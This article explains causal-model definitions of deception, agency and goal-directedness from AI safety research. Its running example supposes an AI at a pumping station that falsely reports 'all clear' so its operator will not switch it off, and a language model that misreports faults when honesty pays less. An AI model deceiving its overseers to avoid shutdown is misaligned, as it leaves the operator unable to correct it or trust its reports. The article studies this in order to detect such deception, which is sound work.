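# Who counts as an agent, and what it believes, in causal definitions of deception, manipulation and human control

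## What must a causal model settle before it can define deception, manipulation or control?

Deception, manipulation and control are everyday words for what one agent does, or could do, to another. Some researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial systems from causing harm, have tried to define them precisely enough that a program could check for them. One line of this work uses causal models, which are networks of variables joined by arrows that show what influences what. Before any of the definitions can apply, somebody has to divide the variables into choices, goals and mere events, and decide which agent each choice and goal belongs to.

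Suppose an AI system runs a pumping station and sends a report each morning to an operator, who can switch it off. One morning the system has a fault but reports "all clear", so the operator leaves it running and the station floods. A false message followed by a bad outcome is not enough for deception, since a stuck fuel gauge can mislead a driver without deceiving her. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a definition from earlier work, under which the system deceives the operator if it intentionally causes her decision and she holds a false belief that the system does not share. Belief is defined here only by behaviour. The operator believes that the system is sound if she acts as though she had observed it to be sound, and would act differently had she observed a fault.

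Anyone who says "the system deceived the operator" is already assuming two agents, a belief, and a model of the situation that lets us ask what each agent would otherwise have done.

### Causal graphs, equations and interventions

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. At the pumping station, the system's condition influences the report, the report influences what the operator does with the switch, and the condition and the switch together influence whether the station floods. Each variable has a structural equation that gives its value from the values of its direct causes, plus a random term for whatever the model leaves out. The equation for the flood might be "flood if the system is faulty and running". The random terms are the only source of chance in the model, so their values determine the value of every other variable.

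An intervention replaces one of these equations from outside. If a technician sets the report to "fault" by hand, the arrow from the system's condition to the report disappears and the other equations stay the same. Unlike an ordinary report, which may be evidence about the machinery, a forced report carries no information about it, though it still influences the operator. A softer intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes without fixing its value.

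Definitions of deception and intention depend on questions about what would have happened, which probabilities alone can't answer, so they need structural equations. For example, given that the operator read "all clear" and left the system on, would she have switched it off had she seen the fault? The standard method for answering has three steps: use what happened to update the random terms, apply the intervention, and work out the result with the remaining equations.

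### Structural causal games

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, define a structural causal game, which is in effect a causal model with some of its equations left blank. It has three kinds of variables. A chance node has an equation from the start, which fixes its value based on its causes and random factors. A decision node has no equation until the agent who owns it supplies one. A utility node holds a number, and its owner is treated as trying to maximize the expected sum of the numbers in its utility nodes.

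An arrow from a variable into a decision node is an information link. It means that the agent sees the variable before choosing, and a missing arrow means that the agent does not. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose based on what it observes, and it may involve chance.

The numbers for the pumping station can come from a signalling game by Sahbane and colleagues, in which a weak defender bluffs a would-be attacker. The system's condition is the one chance node, "sound" with probability 0.9 and "faulty" otherwise. The system decides what to report, with an information link from its condition to that decision. The operator decides whether to switch the system off, with an information link from the report but none from the condition. Her utility is 1 if she leaves a sound system running or switches off a faulty one, and 0 otherwise. The system's utility is 2 if it stays on, plus 1 if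 its report matches its condition.

Suppose the operator's policy is to switch the system off exactly when it reports "fault". An honest system then earns 3 when sound and 1 when faulty, which averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. A system that always reports "all clear" earns 3 when sound and 2 when faulty, which averages 2.9. Always reporting "all clear" is therefore the system's best response, meaning that no other policy would earn more against hers. Her policy is also a best response to the system's, because leaving it on is the right choice nine mornings in ten and she never receives a "fault" report to act on. When every agent's policy is a best response to the others', as here, the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

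This game also has a mirror-image equilibrium, in which the system always reports "fault" and the operator ignores it, but would switch off at an "all clear". Games often have several equilibria, so Hammond and colleagues answer a question about a game separately for each equilibrium, unless there is a reason to favour one of them.

If the system always reports "all clear", the conditions for deception hold on a morning when it is faulty. The operator acts as she would if she had observed that the system was sound, and she would have switched it off if she had observed the fault, so by the behavioural test she believes it is sound. The system sends the same report whether it is sound or faulty, so by the same test it does not believe that it is sound. It sends that report to influence her decision, because if she were going to leave it running anyway, it would earn 3 by reporting honestly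 and only 2.9 by reporting "all clear".

Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that, in games this small, makes this check exhaustively by going through every setting of the chance variables. But the modeller must supply the graph, the identity of the two agents and the proposition at issue, which the program cannot infer. If the modeller relabels the report as a chance node that takes the value "all clear" with probability 1, the system no longer has a policy to choose. It therefore has no intention and does not deceive, even though every observable frequency is unchanged.

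### From influence diagrams to causal games

The practice of marking some nodes as decisions began with influence diagrams in the 1970s, which represented the choices of a single decision-maker. In 2003 Koller and Milch extended them to several agents by giving each decision node and each utility node an owner. Their multi-agent influence diagrams were meant mainly for solving games. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, point out that any game drawn as a tree of moves can also be drawn as such a diagram of at most the same size, though trees sometimes suit asymmetric problems better. They add that large diagrams can often be split into smaller ones, which may make the search for equilibria exponentially faster. They also explain that when an agent settles on a policy, its decision nodes become chance nodes, and that if all agents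 do so, the diagram becomes an ordinary probabilistic network.

The arrows between ordinary variables in these diagrams did not have to be causal. One could use the diagrams to compute an equilibrium, but not, in general, to predict the effect of an outside intervention. In their 2023 paper, Hammond and colleagues required the arrows to be causal, which gives a causal game, and then added structural equations, which gives the structural causal game used here.

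### Interventions that agents can adapt to

Interventions are harder to model in games than in ordinary causal models because the agents may learn of an intervention and change their policies. A pre-policy intervention happens before the agents choose their policies, so they can adapt to it, while a post-policy intervention happens afterward, when they no longer can.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate both with a job market. A worker, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, chooses whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system receives information about the worker's education but not their temperament. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's utility, and going to university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working or 2 if they are lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one.

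For the post-policy case, suppose someone forces the worker to go to university without the firm knowing, so the hiring rule stays the same. The worker's expected payoff is 3.5 if the rule is to hire graduates and −1.5 if the rule is to reject them, which is possible in an equilibrium where nobody studies.

For the pre-policy case, suppose a lottery sends workers to university with probability one half, and the firm learns this before it sets its hiring rule. A degree then carries no information about temperament. The firm earns 0.5 on average by hiring everyone and −0.5 by hiring no one, so it hires everyone, and the worker can expect 4.25. If the same lottery had run in secret while the firm's rule was to hire only non-graduates, the worker could have expected 1.75. The difference comes entirely from what the firm knew when it chose its policy.

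A forecast that ignores adaptation can get even the direction of an effect wrong. The same paper models a proposal by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to stop home insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. In its deliberately simple market, two firms know of the ban in advance and reset their prices. The renewal price rises from £244 to £250 at one firm and £288 at the other, and the average customer's gain from being insured falls from £52 to about £23. When the intervention also removes the cost of switching insurer, that gain rises to £72.

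In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) explain the distinction between pre-policy and post-policy changes in practical terms for systems that learn. They imagine a researcher repeatedly putting a mouse on a small icy grid with some cheese. If the researcher moves the cheese for all trials, the mouse can learn the new location, so the change is pre-policy. A change to a single trial after the mouse has finished learning is post-policy. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would adapt to a pre-policy change, and they record such adaptation in an enlarged diagram called a mechanised causal graph.

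It is also possible for only some agents to know about a change. For example, an operator who quietly fits a second gauge can adapt her policy to it, but the system that reports to her cannot. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) extend the theory to interventions that only some agents see. They prove that any intervention can be built from four operations: fixing a variable, fixing the rule that determines a variable, adding a variable and removing a variable.

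### The three questions of attribution

An attribution for a causal model is a choice of which nodes are decisions, which agent makes each one, what each agent believes, and which model of the world each agent holds. The definitions of deception, manipulation and control all need an attribution, and the pumping station example shows how much they depend on it.

A causal model must settle which nodes are decisions and who makes each one. The report might be the system's own decision. It might equally be a decision by the engineers who wrote the reporting code, in which case any deceiver is one of them. Or it might be a chance node, if a loose wire holds the message at "all clear".

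A causal model must settle what the agents believe. Suppose the operator has orders to keep the pumps on through a storm whatever she learns. She would act the same way if she had observed the fault, so on the behavioural test she does not believe that the system is sound, even if she would sincerely say that it is. The false report therefore no longer counts as deception, although the report and the flood are the same as before.

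A causal model must settle whose model the graph represents. Suppose the operator believes the system is sound with probability 0.9, but the true probability is 0.4. The objective model, which the modeller takes to describe the world as it is, contains 0.4, while the subjective model attributed to the operator contains 0.9. In the objective model, leaving the system on after an uninformative "all clear" is a mistake, because it is right with probability 0.4 and switching off is right with probability 0.6. In the operator's subjective model, leaving it on is sensible. A modeller who had only the 0.4 figure and assumed that the operator acts rationally might conclude that she cares about something other than what her utility node contains.

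Hammond and colleagues set this last question aside by assuming a common prior, which in their games means that all agents know the parameters of the game. They note that one can relax the assumption, but that this adds complexities they do not take up. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, distinguish imperfect information, where a player does not know what has happened in the game, from incomplete information, where a player is unsure how the game itself is set up. A missing information link from the condition to the switch expresses imperfect information, not incomplete information. They model incomplete information with Bayesian games, in which each player has a private type, but the standard version draws the types from a probability distribution that all players share, so it too cannot represent an operator who is wrong about how often her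 system fails.

Misidentifying the agents in a system has already led to wrong conclusions about safety. Kenton and colleagues complain that modellers often assume a causal model without much justification, and they discuss an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. One component, the critic, predicts the reward each action would bring, and another, the actor, chooses actions based on those predictions. A modeller could plausibly treat only the critic as an agent and the actor as part of the machinery. The usual analysis of incentives would then imply that the system is not trying to influence the state of the world or the reward, although in any practical sense it is trying to influence both.

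Their other case is a content recommender whose designers want it not to shift its users' opinions. An earlier proposal was to reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. The graph of that design shows no incentive to influence anyone. But if the designers train the click predictor on past users, as is common in practice, the recommender's policy still depends on how people's opinions change when they see its recommendations. The published graph is the same whether or not the predictor is trained this way, so you can't tell from the graph alone whether the design is safe.

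## How can an experiment show which variables are an agent's decisions?

We can't tell from the pumping station's logs whether the report is the system's decision or a chance node fixed at "all clear". To find out, someone has to change the system's circumstances and see whether the reports change too. Kenton and colleagues build on this idea to define an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects.

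One example is a firm that sets its price to maximize profit. If the firm knew that customers had become more sensitive to price, it would charge a different price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as a valve would, but it is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

### Adaptation and compression

In an earlier account by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a person can predict a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (the intentional stance) or by applying the laws of physics (the physical stance). On this view, whether the system counts as an agent depends on which strategy works better for the person making the predictions.

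In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) calculate the probability that a system is an agent, using only a record of its behaviour. They start with even odds between two kinds of explanation: the system is a device, which maps what it has seen directly to what it does next, or it is an agent, which pursues a goal with occasional mistakes. They then apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to the record.

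The test case was a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Its movements could be explained as those of a device that could react only to its last move and the cell in front of it, or those of an agent trying to reach one of the balloons. After the triangle had run in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to one.

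Whether the triangle seemed to be an agent or a device depended partly on whether the observer thought an agent's goal could change. On one path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An observer who allowed for changes of goal would be almost certain that the triangle was an agent, but one who assumed a fixed goal would think it more likely to be a device.

Kenton and colleagues describe this as a test of how far a goal compresses a system's behaviour. They object that if a system makes only one choice between left and right, the description of its behaviour is already too short to compress. They also object that the test uses only what the system actually does, so it might count something as an agent because its fixed behaviour happens to be optimal, like the rock's. The rock may be a poor illustration, since "stays where it is" is about as short as a device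 description can be. The second objection is stronger for a complicated system with fixed responses.

Orseau and colleagues give the policy network in the Go-playing program AlphaGo as an example of that kind. It is purely reactive, but describing it as wanting to win is much easier than listing its weights. Under the adaptation definition, a trained network like this is generally not an agent on its own, because its policy no longer changes after training, although the training process that produced it is an agent.

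To run the adaptation test, Kenton and colleagues must be able to change how the system's world works, whereas Orseau and colleagues need only a recording of the system.

### Mechanism nodes

Kenton and colleagues keep track of such changes by giving every ordinary variable a partner called a mechanism node, which represents how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism is a set of probabilities for a chance node and a decision rule for a decision node. A mechanised causal graph shows both the ordinary variables and their mechanisms. Each mechanism has an arrow to its own variable and may also have arrows to other mechanisms.

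Causal modellers usually assume that there are no arrows between mechanisms. The physical law that relates temperature to altitude, for example, is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. Agents break this assumption, as when a firm's pricing rule depends on its customers' buying habits. Two agents may each choose a policy based on the other's, so the arrows between mechanisms can form loops, although those between ordinary variables cannot.

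Hammond and colleagues had used mechanism nodes in games whose decision and utility variables were already labelled. Kenton and colleagues start with unlabelled variables because they want the experiment to show which are decisions and which are utilities.

The icy grid from the previous section is their simplest example. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses left or right. It moves the way it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Their mechanisms are, in the same order, the mouse's decision rule, the iciness (*p*) and the cheese's usual location (*q*).

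If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the researcher changes *q* to 0.1, this probability falls to 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30. A mouse that learns about the change will therefore start going left. Other settings give the following results.

| *p* (moves as chosen) | *q* (cheese on right) | Going right succeeds | Going left succeeds | Best choice |
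|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | right |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |

The decision rule depends on both the iciness and the cheese's location, but a careless experiment could miss this. The mouse would keep going right if a researcher changed *p* to 0.25 and *q* to 0.1 together, or only lowered *q* from 0.9 to 0.6. With *p* at 0.5, changing *q* would make no difference. To find every dependence, the researcher has to change one variable at a time, over a wide range, and repeat this with the other variables held at various values.

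### Algorithm 1: finding the graph

Algorithm 1 does this systematically. For each ordered pair of variables, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, varies one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. If it responds under any setting of the fixed variables, the experimenter draws an arrow. The mouse example has six variables, counting mechanisms, and therefore thirty ordered pairs. Seven of these get arrows:

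- Two arrows link ordinary variables, from the mouse's choice to its position and from its position to the cheese.
- Three arrows link each mechanism to its own variable.
- Two arrows link mechanisms, from the iciness and from the cheese's location to the decision rule.

The algorithm reports an error if the arrows do not fit this pattern, for instance if an ordinary variable has no mechanism of its own.

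At this stage the mouse's position and the cheese look alike, since the mouse adapts to changes in the mechanism of either. But the mouse wants the cheese and cares about its position only as a way to get the cheese. To tell goals from means, the experimenter uses what Kenton and colleagues call structural mechanism interventions, which change a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its ordinary causes. For example, the experimenter could give the mouse cheese on half of the trials wherever the mouse ends up.

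An arrow from the mechanism of a variable W to the mechanism of a variable V is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's when the experimenter has stopped other variables from depending on W.
- V's mechanism stops responding to W's when the experimenter has stopped other variables from depending on V.

The arrow from the iciness to the decision rule fails the first condition. If the mouse gets cheese half the time regardless of where it is, it has no reason to care how slippery the floor is. The arrow from the cheese's location passes, because nothing in the model depends on the cheese to begin with. It also meets the second condition, because if the researcher sets the mouse's position by coin toss, the mouse's choice has no effect and the mouse will not adapt to where the cheese is. This arrow is therefore the only terminal edge in the graph.

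The second condition excludes variables that respond to a change for no purpose. Suppose a valve at the pumping station sticks more often when the river has been acidic for months. How often it sticks depends on the river's usual acidity, but this would be true even if the valve affected nothing else, so the arrow is not terminal.

### Algorithm 2: reading off the agents

Algorithm 2 needs no more experiments. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge goes into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge comes out of it. All other variables are chance nodes. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, directly or through other decisions and utilities. For the mouse, this gives one agent with one decision (left or right) and one utility (the cheese), and the position is a chance node.

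In the actor-critic system from the previous section, the actor's utility is the reward that the critic predicts for the chosen action. The critic's utility is an accuracy score, which is higher the closer this prediction is to the actual reward. One terminal edge runs from the prediction's mechanism to the actor's decision rule, and another runs from the accuracy score's mechanism to the critic's decision rule. No terminal edge connects the two pairs, so Algorithm 2 finds two agents. In another example, a learning system takes two actions, either of which a human may override. Both of its decision rules have terminal edges from the same utility, so Algorithm 2 assigns them to one agent. Non-terminal edges also run from the mechanisms of the overrides to the system's decision rules, which means that the system adapts to how it is overridden.

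In the pumping station example, the method can distinguish a lying system from a loose wire. Suppose the operator switches the system off whenever it reports "fault", and only then. When the system's bonus for an accurate report was 1, always reporting "all clear" gave a slightly higher average reward than honest reporting. Now suppose the system's owners raise the bonus to 3 and let the system learn about the change. Always reporting "all clear" now gives an average reward of 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7, while honest reporting gives 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8. The system should start to report its faults, but a loose wire would keep producing "all clear". However, the reports would also change in this way if engineers would rewrite the reporting code in response to the new bonus. The experiment can therefore show that the report depends on a decision, but not whether that decision is the system's or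 the engineers'.

### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that Algorithm 1 followed by Algorithm 2 recovers exactly the right game graph if the real system is a game that meets five assumptions:

1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, and paths from its decisions to its utilities link them into a single group that is separate from every other agent's.
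2. Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent responds optimally, in every situation where it has to choose.
3. When several decision rules are equally good, an agent always breaks the tie in the same way, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decision nodes have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its causes.

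The proof gives each agent an incentive that it cannot ignore. Suppose a decision between two options, A and B, can affect one of the agent's utilities. The fifth assumption lets the experimenter set that utility to 1 if the agent picks A and 0 if it picks B, and the second implies that the agent picks A. If the experimenter then reverses the payoffs, the agent switches to B, which shows that there is an edge from the utility's mechanism to the decision rule. If the experimenter instead makes the decision inconsequential, every rule is equally good and the third assumption keeps the agent from switching, so the edge is terminal.

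A variable that nobody values cannot be misidentified as a utility, because once nothing else depends on it, changing its mechanism cannot affect anyone's utility, so no agent responds. But the proof that chance nodes cannot be misidentified as decisions relies directly on the fourth assumption, that only agents adapt for the sake of consequences, so the theorem does not establish that claim.

The second assumption is the hardest to meet in practice, because an agent can respond optimally only if it knows what has changed. A human can be told, but the mouse has to learn from repeated trials. The researcher should measure its decision rule only after it has finished learning, which for complete precision would take infinitely many trials. If the mouse has not noticed that the cheese has moved, it will keep going right, just as the rock would stay the same size in a wider pipe. A system that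 does not respond might not be an agent, or it might have missed the change or failed to work out what to do. The theorem also excludes agents with false beliefs about the change, although definitions of deception depend on false beliefs.

When the five assumptions don't all hold, Kenton and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee. Their method will still find a decision if the model includes one of the agent's utilities, or a variable on the path to it, that matters enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must also make an intervention that changes the agent's best policy, in a way that lets the agent respond. Even then, the method may label some variables as decisions when they are not.

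### Translating between the two kinds of graph

Algorithm 3 does the reverse, converting a game graph into a mechanised causal graph. For each decision, it uses a graphical test devised by Koller and Milch to work out which mechanisms the agent would need to know about to choose well. The modeller imagines an extra, unseen cause of some variable and asks whether that cause could still carry information about the agent's utilities, given the agent's observations and decision. If so, the algorithm draws an arrow from the variable's mechanism to the decision rule. The arrow is terminal if the variable is one of the agent's utilities and the decision can affect it without going through another of the agent's utilities.

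At the pumping station, the operator sees only the report, so her decision rule depends on how often the system fails, and an arrow runs from the failure rate to that rule. If she could see the system's condition directly, she would know what to do whether failures were common or rare, and the arrow would disappear.

Under the five assumptions, translating a game graph into a mechanised graph and back always returns the original. Starting from a mechanised graph can lose information, because a game graph cannot record an arrow into the mechanism of a chance or utility node. For example, the translation would lose the arrow from the river's acidity to the sticking valve and the dependence that made the recommender's published graph ambiguous. Kenton and colleagues prove that translating a mechanised graph into a game graph and back returns the original only if the mechanised graph comes from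 a game that meets the assumptions and every mechanism with an incoming arrow also has an incoming terminal edge. They conclude that a modeller can trust an analysis of incentives based on a game graph only when no arrows go into the mechanisms of its chance and utility nodes.

### Objections and later work

Some readers have doubted that anyone could carry out this procedure on a physical system. Commenting on a forum post about the paper by Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov argued that the formalism gives a modeller no way to tell which variables are ordinary and which are mechanisms. He added that if nobody can intervene on a mechanism, and it can be observed only through the variable it controls, the modeller can define it as anything. Another commenter thought the definition did more to clarify how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to do it.

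One author replied that the division arises naturally in a repeated game, and pointed to an example in an appendix. In the example, an algorithm repeatedly chooses an option and receives a reward, and its decision rule in the second round depends on what happened in the first. If the modeller leaves out the first round's events and merges each mechanism across rounds, the result is a single decision rule that depends on a single reward mechanism. On this account, mechanisms are whatever persists from one round to the next.

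This works well for a system that learns between rounds and keeps its policy fixed within them. But Leventov pointed out that people can change their policy after a single event, and that other agents can anticipate this. For agents like these, an event within a round can change a mechanism, which makes it harder to distinguish events from mechanisms.

The same author also played down whether the experiments are practical, writing that they are valuable mainly because someone could run them in principle. In the paper, Kenton and colleagues mostly reason out what each intervention would do instead of collecting data. This reasoning is enough to catch a badly drawn graph, but it does not show that the algorithms would work with noisy measurements or agents that learn imperfectly.

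Someone also has to choose the variables the algorithms use. The 2022 paper's abstract describes discovering agents from empirical data, while a later version, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, describes discovering their presence "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) claim more broadly, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, that whether any system is an agent depends on a frame of reference the observer chooses.

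Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, extend the approach to groups. They note that if anything that behaves optimally for some utility is an agent, then every variable is an agent, including the rock's size, because every action is optimal when the utility is constant. They therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour also differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms, which restores the requirement that agents adapt.

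They also treat a utility as a function of the variables rather than as a variable. Suppose one person wants there to be as many bicycles as possible and another wants as few as possible. The number of bicycles fixes both utilities, so separate utility nodes would misrepresent a logical relationship between the utilities as a causal one.

Jørgensen and colleagues then ask when a simpler model, which merges or omits some variables, still predicts the effects of interventions correctly. They prove that merging variables whose mechanisms never respond to anything, such as variables describing rocks, cannot produce a non-trivial agent. This assumes that the simpler model keeps different values of the combined variable's causes distinct, and that every intervention in the simpler model corresponds to one in the detailed model. They also prove that the actor-critic system can validly be modelled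 as a single agent pursuing reward, which Kenton and colleagues had suggested without explaining why.

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested in simulation whether a country can be treated as an agent. They divided 1,000 citizens among five countries, each of which voted on how much to pollute, and changed the citizens' preferences. They then predicted how pollution would respond, either by treating each country as an agent with its own utility or by assuming that nothing would change. Treating countries as agents cut the average error from 1.254 to 0.062 under a voting system designed to encourage honest voting, and from 1.248 to 0.142 when the median vote won. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, treating countries as agents increased the error from 4.645 to 5.077. The researchers kept the simulation simple and used a neural network to fit the link between citizens' preferences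 and countries' utilities. The poor result for random choice may partly reflect how hard that link was to learn.

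## Why can two models of one system disagree about who the agents are?

The discovery algorithms sort whatever variables a modeller gives them. Two modellers who choose different variables can therefore run the experiments correctly and still find different decisions and utilities. Kenton and colleagues call a choice of variables a frame, and accept that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the frame.

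### Leaving variables out

In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds the thermometer from it, and the readings are either correct or not. Three modellers describe this process, and two of them leave something out.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness | thermometer |
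| thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness | none |
| blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer | none |

The first modeller finds that the designer would draw a different blueprint if temperature were measured on a different scale, so the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its utility. The second modeller leaves out the blueprint. The thermometer would still change with the scale, and no earlier variable in the model could explain the change, so the algorithm labels the thermometer as the decision. The third modeller leaves out correctness. Nothing in that model depends on the thermometer, so the designer seems to want a particular thermometer for its own sake, and the algorithm labels the thermometer as a utility.

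In general, if a modeller leaves out a decision, the variables it directly influences will be labelled as decisions. If a modeller leaves out a utility, the variables that directly influence it will be labelled as utilities. Kenton and colleagues do not regard these results as contradictory, because the thermometer's mechanism means something different in each model. In the first model it is the way a blueprint becomes a thermometer, while in the second it is whatever determines which thermometers get made, including the designer.

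The same thing happens at the pumping station if engineers would rewrite the reporting code whenever the bonus for accuracy changed. In a model that includes the code, the code is a decision and the report is a chance node. In a model without the code, the report is a decision. Both models have one agent behind the report, with the same utility, because the algorithm groups decisions with utilities. It doesn't label the agents, so the modeller chooses whether to call this one "the system" or "the engineers".

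An agent in a model can also stop being one when the system changes. In a forum post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler to keep his grass green. If the sprinkler breaks, he is no longer an agent in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass. He can still walk around his garden, though, and would be an agent in a model that included his walks.

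Kenton and colleagues advise that it should be clear how to measure and change each variable, and that no value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another. This narrows the choice of variables, but they add that the level of detail may still affect whether the algorithms find any agents.

### One agent or two in the actor-critic system

The actor-critic system shows how much can depend on the level of detail. Suppose the actor chooses between actions A and B, each of which leads to either a good state or a bad one. The system receives a reward with probability 0.9 in the good state and 0.2 in the bad state. Action A leads to the good state with probability 0.3, and action B does so with probability 0.6. The expected rewards are therefore:

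- 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 for A
- 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 for B

An accurate critic predicts these two numbers, and the actor, which wants the highest prediction, chooses B.

Suppose an experimenter changes the world so that B leads to the good state with probability only 0.1. B's expected reward falls to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. After further training, the critic lowers its prediction for B, and the actor switches to A. But if the experimenter also holds the critic's predictions at 0.41 for A and 0.62 for B, the actor keeps choosing B, because it responds only to those predictions.

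When the discovery procedure tests the actor in the full model, it holds the critic's decision rule fixed. It therefore finds that the critic responds to how actions lead to states and that the actor does not, and neither of the two agents it finds pursues reward.

A coarser model keeps only the action, the state and the reward. Because the critic is not in this model, the experimenter no longer holds it fixed, and it adapts in the background. The action now responds to changes in how states arise and how they are rewarded, and the procedure identifies a single agent whose utility is the reward. The state and the reward both lie on the path from the agent's decision to its utility, so under the usual analysis the agent has an incentive to influence them.

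The mistaken safety analysis uses a graph in which the actor is a chance node, so the state and the reward do not lie on any path from the critic's decision to its utility. A chance node's rule is fixed, so this graph implies that the action stays at B after the experimenter's change, when it actually switches to A. The other two graphs have different numbers of agents, but both predict the switch.

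The two-agent graph has its own drawback. Kenton and colleagues point out that the usual incentive analysis applies only to graphs with one agent. They do not supply an analysis for several agents, which would have to capture the influence that the actor and the critic exert together.

### Trained policies and the processes that train them

A frame also covers a period of time. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on when the room gets cold, which makes the room colder, so on the adaptation test the thermostat is not an agent. But if the designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They reason the same way about frozen policies and the training that produces them. In their view, simple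 agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

MacDermott and colleagues similarly note in their forum post that adaptation can happen on different timescales. For example, a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest changing mechanisms over different periods to measure how quickly a system adapts. They also note that language models can learn some things from the prompt, which makes these models harder to classify than a thermostat.

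A language model's weights usually stay the same while people use it, but its replies depend on everything earlier in the conversation. Suppose such a model runs the pumping station, and its instructions at the start of each month state the bonus for accurate reports. When the bonus is 1, it always reports "all clear", and when the bonus is 3, it reports faults honestly.

One modeller could treat the instructions as something the model observes. The model then has one fixed rule for turning text into reports, which only further training would change, so it is not an agent. Another could treat the instructions as the way to tell the model about that month's game, and treat its behaviour for the rest of the month as its decision rule. That rule changes with the bonus, so the model is an agent. The two modellers agree about every report the model would write.

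The second description seems more useful for predicting what a deployed model will do when its circumstances change, provided the model receives information about the change. If the owners raise the bonus without telling the model or giving it any feedback, the model cannot adapt to that change and is in the same position as the thermostat.

### Measuring goal-directedness by degree

The adaptation test gives a yes-or-no answer, but a language model may respond to some changes and ignore others. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical score for goal-directedness instead. The score measures how much assuming that a variable pursues a given utility helps to predict the variable's behaviour.

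In their example, a mouse sees whether some cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. They work out how a cheese-seeking mouse would behave at every level of competence, making its choices as random as that level allows, and find the level that best predicts the real mouse. They then take the average natural logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to the mouse's actual moves. The average is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a 50/50 guess, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

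A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. The score does not change if the modeller multiplies the utility by a constant, and it is zero when the decision cannot affect the utility.

Unlike the adaptation test, this measure can give a high score to a frozen policy. MacDermott and colleagues also see an advantage in not having to label variables as ordinary or mechanism nodes. But the measure looks only at what the system does in the situation being modelled, so the rock that happens to fit a pipe gets the maximum score if a modeller treats its size as a choice between two sizes and blocking the pipe as the utility. The maximum also rises with the number of options, from 0.69 for two to 1.39 for four, so it depends on how finely the modeller divides the options.

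Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including this one, don't separate how hard a system tries from how capable it is. They compare a model's performance on a task with the performance it could achieve by making full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (achievable − random)

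Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's abilities would allow 17 cm, and it builds towers of 16 cm, its score is 0.5.

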